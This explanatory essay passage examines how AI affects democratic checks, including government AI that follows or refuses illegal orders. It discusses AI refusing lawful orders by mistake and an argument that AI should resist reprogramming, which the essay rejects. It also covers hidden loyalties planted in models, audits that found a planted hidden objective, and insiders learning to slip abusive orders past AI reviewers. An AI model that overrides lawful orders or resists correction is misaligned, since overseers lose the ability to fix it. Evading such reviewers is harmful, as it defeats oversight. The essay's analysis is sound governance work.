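Critics also object that the rules restrict political speech. In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a fake advertisement that used an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her candidacy. California soon passed a law against deceptive AI-generated election content that exempted labeled satire, but the required label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. He sued, and in 2025 a federal judge struck the law down for violating the First Amendment. The judge also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because federal law protects platforms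 from liability for what users post.

The objection is strongest against bans, because false claims and satire were part of politics long before AI and voters can usually hear a reply. It is weaker against requiring a short label on a realistic fake, or against a ban on giving voters the wrong polling date.

An incumbent could most easily turn rules on deepfakes against opponents if he controls the people who decide what counts as deceptive. Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods lets any minister order a correction. In December 2019, the manpower minister used it against an opposition party's posts about employment, and the party had to display the corrections while it challenged them. Whether or not the posts were accurate, the government was judging a dispute about its own record. A deepfake law with the same design would let a minister label a genuine recording of a bribe as fake,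 and a court might not overturn that decision until after the election.

Even an impartial regulator could favour the government in practice. Suppose it receives 1,000 complaints about genuine videos and wrongly upholds 5% of them. If the ruling party's supporters used AI to write 900 complaints against opposition videos, and the other 100 were against government videos, the regulator would remove 45 opposition videos and five government ones. To limit this, a law could require labels instead of removal, leave disputed cases to a court, and apply the same rules to ministries as to parties.

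### AI as an aid to public scrutiny

Citizens and journalists can also use AI to examine the government. Many official records are already public, but few people have time to read them. Summerfield and colleagues hope that AI could check facts automatically and tell people about their rights. They also describe an experiment in which AI suggested more polite wording to Americans arguing about gun control. Participants accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions and the conversations improved, though better conversations don't by themselves make a government more accountable.

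Volunteers on a Brazilian project called Serenata de Amor built a program to look for unusual expense claims by members of Congress, such as very expensive meals. In early 2017 they reported 629 suspicious claims by 216 members of the lower house. The program used much simpler methods than today's language models, and it worked because Brazil published the receipts. Officials still had to decide whether to ask for the money back.

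In California, the news organisation CalMatters runs Digital Democracy, a database of legislators' speeches, votes and donations that uses AI to suggest stories to reporters. CalMatters journalists used the data to show that Democratic legislators voted "no" less than 1% of the time and often avoided recording a vote on bills they didn't want to oppose openly. To find this by hand, a reporter would have had to go through more than a million votes.

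People who rely on AI summaries also need them to be accurate. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries check about 3,000 answers that four popular AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem. Newer models may do better. A professional can also check an answer against the original document, but a citizen who wants to know how her council spent its money may not do so.

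These examples show that AI can make it easier to scrutinize governments, but there is little evidence yet that it changes what governments do. It helps most where the government publishes its records and a newspaper, court or opposition party can use what AI finds. A government that wants to avoid this scrutiny can stop publishing its records.

The table orders the checks by the strength of the evidence that they protect democracy. The last column is a judgement about how much each check relies on conditions that AI could remove.

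| Check | Evidence that it works | Conditions AI could remove | Dependence on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Predict survival in the largest data set | Officials who obey rulings; evidence that arrives in time | High |
| Election officials | Helped in almost half of recent recoveries | Honest local staff, though paper records would remain | Low |
| Opposition parties | Many cases, especially of broad coalitions | Freedom to organise and raise money without being watched | High |
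| Legislatures | Disputed; a ruling-party majority seems to matter most | Staff who can understand what the executive is doing | Medium |
| Press and civil society | Well-documented cases, but hard to separate from other causes | Confidential sources; an audience that reads the original reporting | High |
| Federalism | A few cases | Separate regional staff and computer systems | Medium |
| Campaign rules on AI | Weak | Regulators who can see what AI tells voters | High |

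## Controls on the government's own AI systems

Court rulings and election defeats restrain a government only if people carry out the rulings and recognise the results. As AI systems take over more of that work, these checks will depend on how the systems respond to illegal orders. Lawyers and AI researchers have proposed several controls, most of which would have to be in place before a crisis, while the leaders they restrain are still willing to accept them.

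### AI that refuses illegal orders

A law-following AI serves the person it works for but refuses illegal orders, and it won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. If a minister asked it to find out who leaked a memo, for example, it wouldn't hack a journalist's phone. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require this kind of AI in high-stakes settings such as government. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only to keep its boss out of trouble and would hack the phone if it expected nobody to find out.

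Earlier proposals for law-abiding machines mostly had programmers translate a few rules into code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions directly, so they could follow much more of the law and consult human lawyers about hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues prioritize core parts of constitutional and criminal law, because a system that had to obey every minor rule might be too cumbersome to use.

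They argue that punishing people afterwards won't be enough, and give the example of a prisoner who needs medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. In the United States, the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI warden forged the note, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant law allows lawsuits only against a "person", the medical staff acted on a forged note, and some states have almost complete immunity from such lawsuits.

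An AI system also lacks some of the reasons human officials have to refuse illegal orders. The Institute for Law & AI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* mentions two: the law protects officials from dismissal for refusing to break it, and a later president's prosecutors might charge those who obeyed. More than 40 scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few of them disputed that the threat of liability would restrain a government's AI less than it restrains officials. They didn't reach a consensus on how strictly such systems should obey the law.

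Developers would train the government's AI systems, and an independent party would have to test them before an agency could use them. Courts could overturn decisions made by systems that failed the test. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that Congress could require the government to use chips that run only certified AI agents.

An executive could weaken these controls by appointing a friendly certifier or persuading the legislature to grant exemptions. It could credibly justify exemptions on national security grounds, because a weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target endangers the soldiers relying on it. A ruling party could also change the law. Fidesz redrew Hungary's constituencies through legislation, so an AI system designed to follow the law would have helped draw the map.

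### When president, legislature and court disagree

Suppose a president declares an emergency the day after a close election. He claims that foreign agents have tampered with the ballots in three cities and orders the army's AI-controlled vehicles to collect them. An emergency law lets him "protect essential infrastructure". That evening the legislature votes to end the emergency, but police have kept some members out, and the president says the vote is invalid because too few were present. The next morning the highest court orders the army, by five votes to four, to leave the ballots alone. The attorney general replies that the court has no authority over military operations.

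Instructing the vehicles to obey the law doesn't settle what they should do, because everyone involved has a legal argument. The president would want them to follow his interpretation of the law. In the United States, an executive order of February 2025 already requires executive branch employees to follow the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general. Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* interprets the dismissal of three senior military lawyers that month as part of an effort to weaken legal obstacles inside the executive. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require AI systems to reject a president's interpretation. If it couldn't, an AI system designed to follow the law might accept the president's interpretation and collect the ballots.

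A system that followed the court's ruling would stop the vehicles, but only the next morning. To act sooner, it could predict how the court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to US federal judges having to predict how a state's highest court would interpret state law. The system would have to ignore illegitimate ways of winning, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. Prediction has limits, because many rules that bind the executive never come before a court, and an overnight guess about a five-to-four decision might be little better than chance.

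Courts can also side with a ruler who has lost an election. Venezuela's supreme court endorsed Nicolás Maduro's claim of victory in 2024, so an AI system that followed the court's rulings would have helped him stay in power. Forethought adds that if every powerful AI system deferred completely to one court or committee, its members could stage a coup themselves. Today, soldiers would probably ignore judges who announced they were taking over the government. A system could instead follow its prediction of what the judges would say if they were acting in good faith, but Forethought admits that this is hard to define.

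The system could also interpret the law for itself. It would then have to choose between the literal meaning of "essential infrastructure", which might include ballots, and the purpose of the emergency law, which was probably to protect things like power stations. Every copy of the system would reach the same conclusion, so an unusual interpretation could take effect across the whole government at once.

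| Whose reading the system follows | Before the court rules | After the court rules | When this works badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president's | Collects the ballots | Still collects them | The president is breaking the law |
| The legislature's | Stops if it accepts the disputed vote | The same | The ruling party controls the legislature |
| The court's orders | Collects the ballots | Stops | The court is slow or captured |
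| A prediction of the court's ruling | Depends on the prediction | Stops | No court is likely to hear the case |
| Its own | Depends on its training | Might ignore the court | Every copy makes the same mistake |

None of these is safe in every country, but the system can handle this case without a complete theory of law. It could leave the ballots where they were, with both parties watching them, until the court ruled. Waiting would do little harm here because nobody needs to move the ballots that night. Always waiting for a court would be a bad rule, because in another case an armed gang might be burning the ballots or a defeated president might be refusing to leave office. A legislature could therefore list in advance the orders that always need a court's approval, such as seizing ballots or arresting legislators, and let the system act on most others.

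### Refusing orders and resisting them

AI that overrules elected officials is dangerous too. Suppose officials give a system 1,000 orders, 20 of them illegal, and it refuses any order it judges illegal. If it judges legality correctly 95% of the time, it would refuse 19 of the illegal orders and 49 of the lawful ones, so 72% of its refusals would be mistakes. The elected government would be unable to do some of what it promised, and the people who trained the system would have a veto that voters never approved.

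A system that always obeyed would carry out all 20 illegal orders, and one of those might end free elections. Whether that danger outweighs the danger of mistaken refusals depends on what happens after a refusal. If a judge reviews it within hours, or a human officer has to take personal responsibility for the order, the 49 mistaken refusals cause some delay. If the system can lock a minister out of his ministry whenever it thinks he is breaking the law, a single mistake could amount to a coup. AI that refuses orders is therefore much safer than AI that enforces its own view of the law.

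Carl Shulman would go somewhat further and have AI systems resist illegal reprogramming. He told 80,000 Hours that refusing to overthrow democracy is no use if the systems "will not defend themselves from just being reprogrammed by an illegal attempt". But a system that resists reprogramming might also resist engineers who are trying to correct a fault, and AI companies still had many faults to correct in 2026. It would be safer to rely on people and locks outside the system to block illegal changes.

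### Protection against retraining and hidden loyalties

Engineers retrain models routinely, and even a small amount of extra training could make a model comply with requests it used to refuse. Forethought recommends that developers split the work between separate teams, have several people review the code, and require more than one person's permission for access to unrestricted models. Developers could also compute a digital fingerprint of a model as soon as they finish training it. This is a short code calculated from all the numbers that make up the model, and changing any of those numbers would almost certainly change the code. A court and a legislature could each keep a copy of the fingerprint and regularly check that it still matches the model in use.

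The fingerprint would reveal a secret replacement of the model, but it doesn't cover the instructions that officials give the model, and it wouldn't reveal a hidden loyalty built in from the start. An executive could also show inspectors the approved model while running a different one elsewhere. A rule that three of five officials must approve changes would hardly restrain a president who appoints three of them.

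Under Forethought's proposal, independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties. They would have access to the model and its training data, and ideally also to the training code and a record of every change to it. If a company won't give outsiders that much access, its own staff could do the deeper inspection while outsiders do a more limited one.

In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model that the researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Three teams discovered it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its training data or internal workings, failed. This is encouraging evidence that audits can work with enough access, but the objective was fairly harmless and had been planted for a test. A government trying to hide a system's loyalty could choose the auditor, classify the training data, or demand delivery of the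 system before the audit was finished.

### Several suppliers and divided command

Buying AI systems from several companies limits how much of the state a hidden loyalty in one company's systems could affect. But the defence ministry would normally do the buying, so it could remove this protection by giving most contracts to one obedient supplier. A legislature could make that harder by, for example, capping any one company's share of the systems that guard the capital.

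Forethought thinks no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and describes two safeguards. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, so a general planning a coup would still have to persuade many people. Or a large force could act together only if several senior officials approved the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. A president could get around both safeguards by replacing the officers or officials, though replacing hundreds of junior officers would take longer and attract more attention than replacing a few generals.

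More tentatively, Forethought suggests banning AI weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising. This would keep much of the old protection that soldiers could refuse to shoot. A ruler might claim that the protesters were foreign fighters, so the rule would need to specify who decides whether they are. Forethought also wants a remote off-switch that works even if the AI malfunctions. Several people would have to control it jointly, because a single controller could disable everyone else's forces.

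### Access, logs and whistleblowers

A legislature or court can supervise a ministry better if its AI is as good as the ministry's. Forethought recommends that whenever a head of state or chief executive has access to a model, people from all major parties, auditors and company staff should have it too. Access to the same models may not be enough. If the ministry can run 10,000 copies of a model and the committee investigating it can run only ten, the committee will fall behind, so the rule would need to cover computing power too. A government could also share the model but keep secret the documents that its overseers need to examine.

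Logs record who gave a system an order and what the system did. Reviewers can use them to find abuse that looks harmless in any one conversation, such as 50 officials each asking for a small part of a plan to take over the election commission. The executive shouldn't hold the only copy, because it could delete the evidence. Peterson warns that insiders could learn how to get abusive orders past an AI reviewer, and argues that governments should judge safeguards partly by how much a later, hostile government could learn from them. Officials therefore shouldn't be free to make hundreds of failed attempts, and outsiders should be able to see the failed attempts too.

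Some evidence will reach outsiders only if a person or a system reports it. Forethought recommends giving employees secure channels and protection from retaliation, and having AI systems alert independent bodies if somebody asks for help with a coup. A government could stop employees from reporting by prosecuting them for revealing secrets. Automating their jobs would be even more effective, because fewer people could then report anything.

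### The objection about misuse

Giving more people access to powerful AI also gives spies and criminals more chances to steal or misuse it. Suppose each organisation with a copy of a dangerous model has an independent 0.5% chance of losing it in a given year. With ten organisations, the chance that at least one loses it is about 4.9%. Wider access to a model that could help someone design a biological weapon might not be worth that risk.

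One reply is that overseers don't need their own copies because they could use the model on a secure server that recorded every request. This would make theft much harder, although a dishonest user could still misuse the model. Forethought would also vary access by ability. Companies could release most planning and analysis tools to the public, while hacking tools would go first to people who protect important systems. Military research would stay restricted, and several government bodies would supervise it.

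Forethought's other reply is that coups become much less likely when access expands from one person to several trusted groups, while the danger from terrorists rises mainly when access becomes very wide. This makes sense for a parliamentary committee or a court, but it is a weaker argument for giving access to foreign governments and journalists, who Forethought also says might receive some abilities. Denying everyone access to a model would avoid the dilemma only if nobody could get around the restriction, because the first person who did would have sole access.

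### Who approves the rules

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman argues that a contest between two parties shouldn't have a referee from one of them. He therefore wants rival political factions to audit security AI jointly, and a large supermajority to approve the principles that govern it. Each side could then use experts and tools it trusted to check that the systems wouldn't join a coup.

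He cites the US Federal Election Commission, which has members from both parties. The commission also shows how such a body can fail, because it needs four votes for most important decisions and fell below four members in 2025 after Trump dismissed one and others left.

A supermajority doesn't always need votes from more than one party. Hungary's new governing party could meet a two-thirds requirement alone. Requiring consent from the largest opposition party would be a stronger rule, but that party could then block urgent repairs. The law would have to specify in advance whether a disputed system keeps running, switches off or goes back to the last version that both sides approved.

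Shulman also proposes very rapid judicial review. South Korea's martial law ended within hours, long before the Constitutional Court ruled on it. Lawfare's *The Week That Was* reports warnings that unclear US law could let a president deploy troops during an election before the courts could act.

Fast rulings would be dangerous if one judge could change how every government AI system interpreted the law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. If one judge in ten would accept an extreme interpretation, a government that could pick its judge would always find one. A single random judge would accept it 10% of the time, but a majority of three random judges would do so only 2.8% of the time:

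$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

Shulman suggests holding elections more often if technological change speeds up tenfold or more. At ten times the usual pace, a four-year term would contain 40 years' worth of change. Britain's Parliament could shorten terms with an ordinary law, while the United States would need a constitutional amendment. The law should fix election dates in advance so that a government can't call each election when its propaganda has been most effective.

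A leader who was already seizing power would not accept these controls. Forethought replies that many leaders are opportunists who would never plan a coup but might take an easy chance. It also argues that politicians have a reason to agree to the controls now, because none of them knows who will be in office when AI becomes powerful enough to help a leader seize power.

### What binds governments in late 2026

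Few of these controls bind governments yet. Some AI companies have published rules about illegitimate power. Under Anthropic's constitution, its general Claude models should refuse to help with a power grab even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using its models for mass surveillance or for eroding participation in civic life. But the companies can change these rules, and a government can press for different terms, as the US Defense Department did with Anthropic, or buy from another company.

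In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators might notice an executive building a secret loyalty into a model. But neither they nor the auditors required by the voluntary White House accord would have the right to inspect the model once it is in use inside a defence ministry.

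American state laws on advanced AI mainly target developers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Illinois's SB 315 also covers AI developers. Neither measure could control how a federal department uses a model, because states can't directly regulate federal operations.

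The European Union's AI Act binds governments. It bans some kinds of social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. From December 2027 it will also require human oversight and record-keeping for many high-risk systems, including some that decide who gets public benefits. But it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when private contractors run them. The Act does apply if ordinary police use an army's system, so a government that wanted to avoid it would have a reason to describe monitoring protesters as national security.

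Many countries have also endorsed a political declaration that military AI must comply with the laws of war. The declaration isn't legally binding, and the laws of war apply to armed conflict, so they wouldn't normally cover a president who sent robots to close parliament.

| Measure | Does it bind companies? | Does it bind governments? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' published rules | Only by their own promise | Only through contracts and the models' refusals |
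| Embedded evaluators | Only by their own promise | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | It doesn't control federal use of AI |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, except for purely military, defence and national security uses |
| Declaration on military AI | No | By political promise |

Most of these ideas work only in a state where power is already divided. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes the same point about its proposed checks and balances, which are designed for liberal democracies. An autocrat has no independent court to hold the fingerprint and no opposition party to approve an update. Foreign suppliers could still refuse to give him their best models, as Shulman suggests they should if North Korea wanted AI for propaganda, but he could use models that anyone can download.
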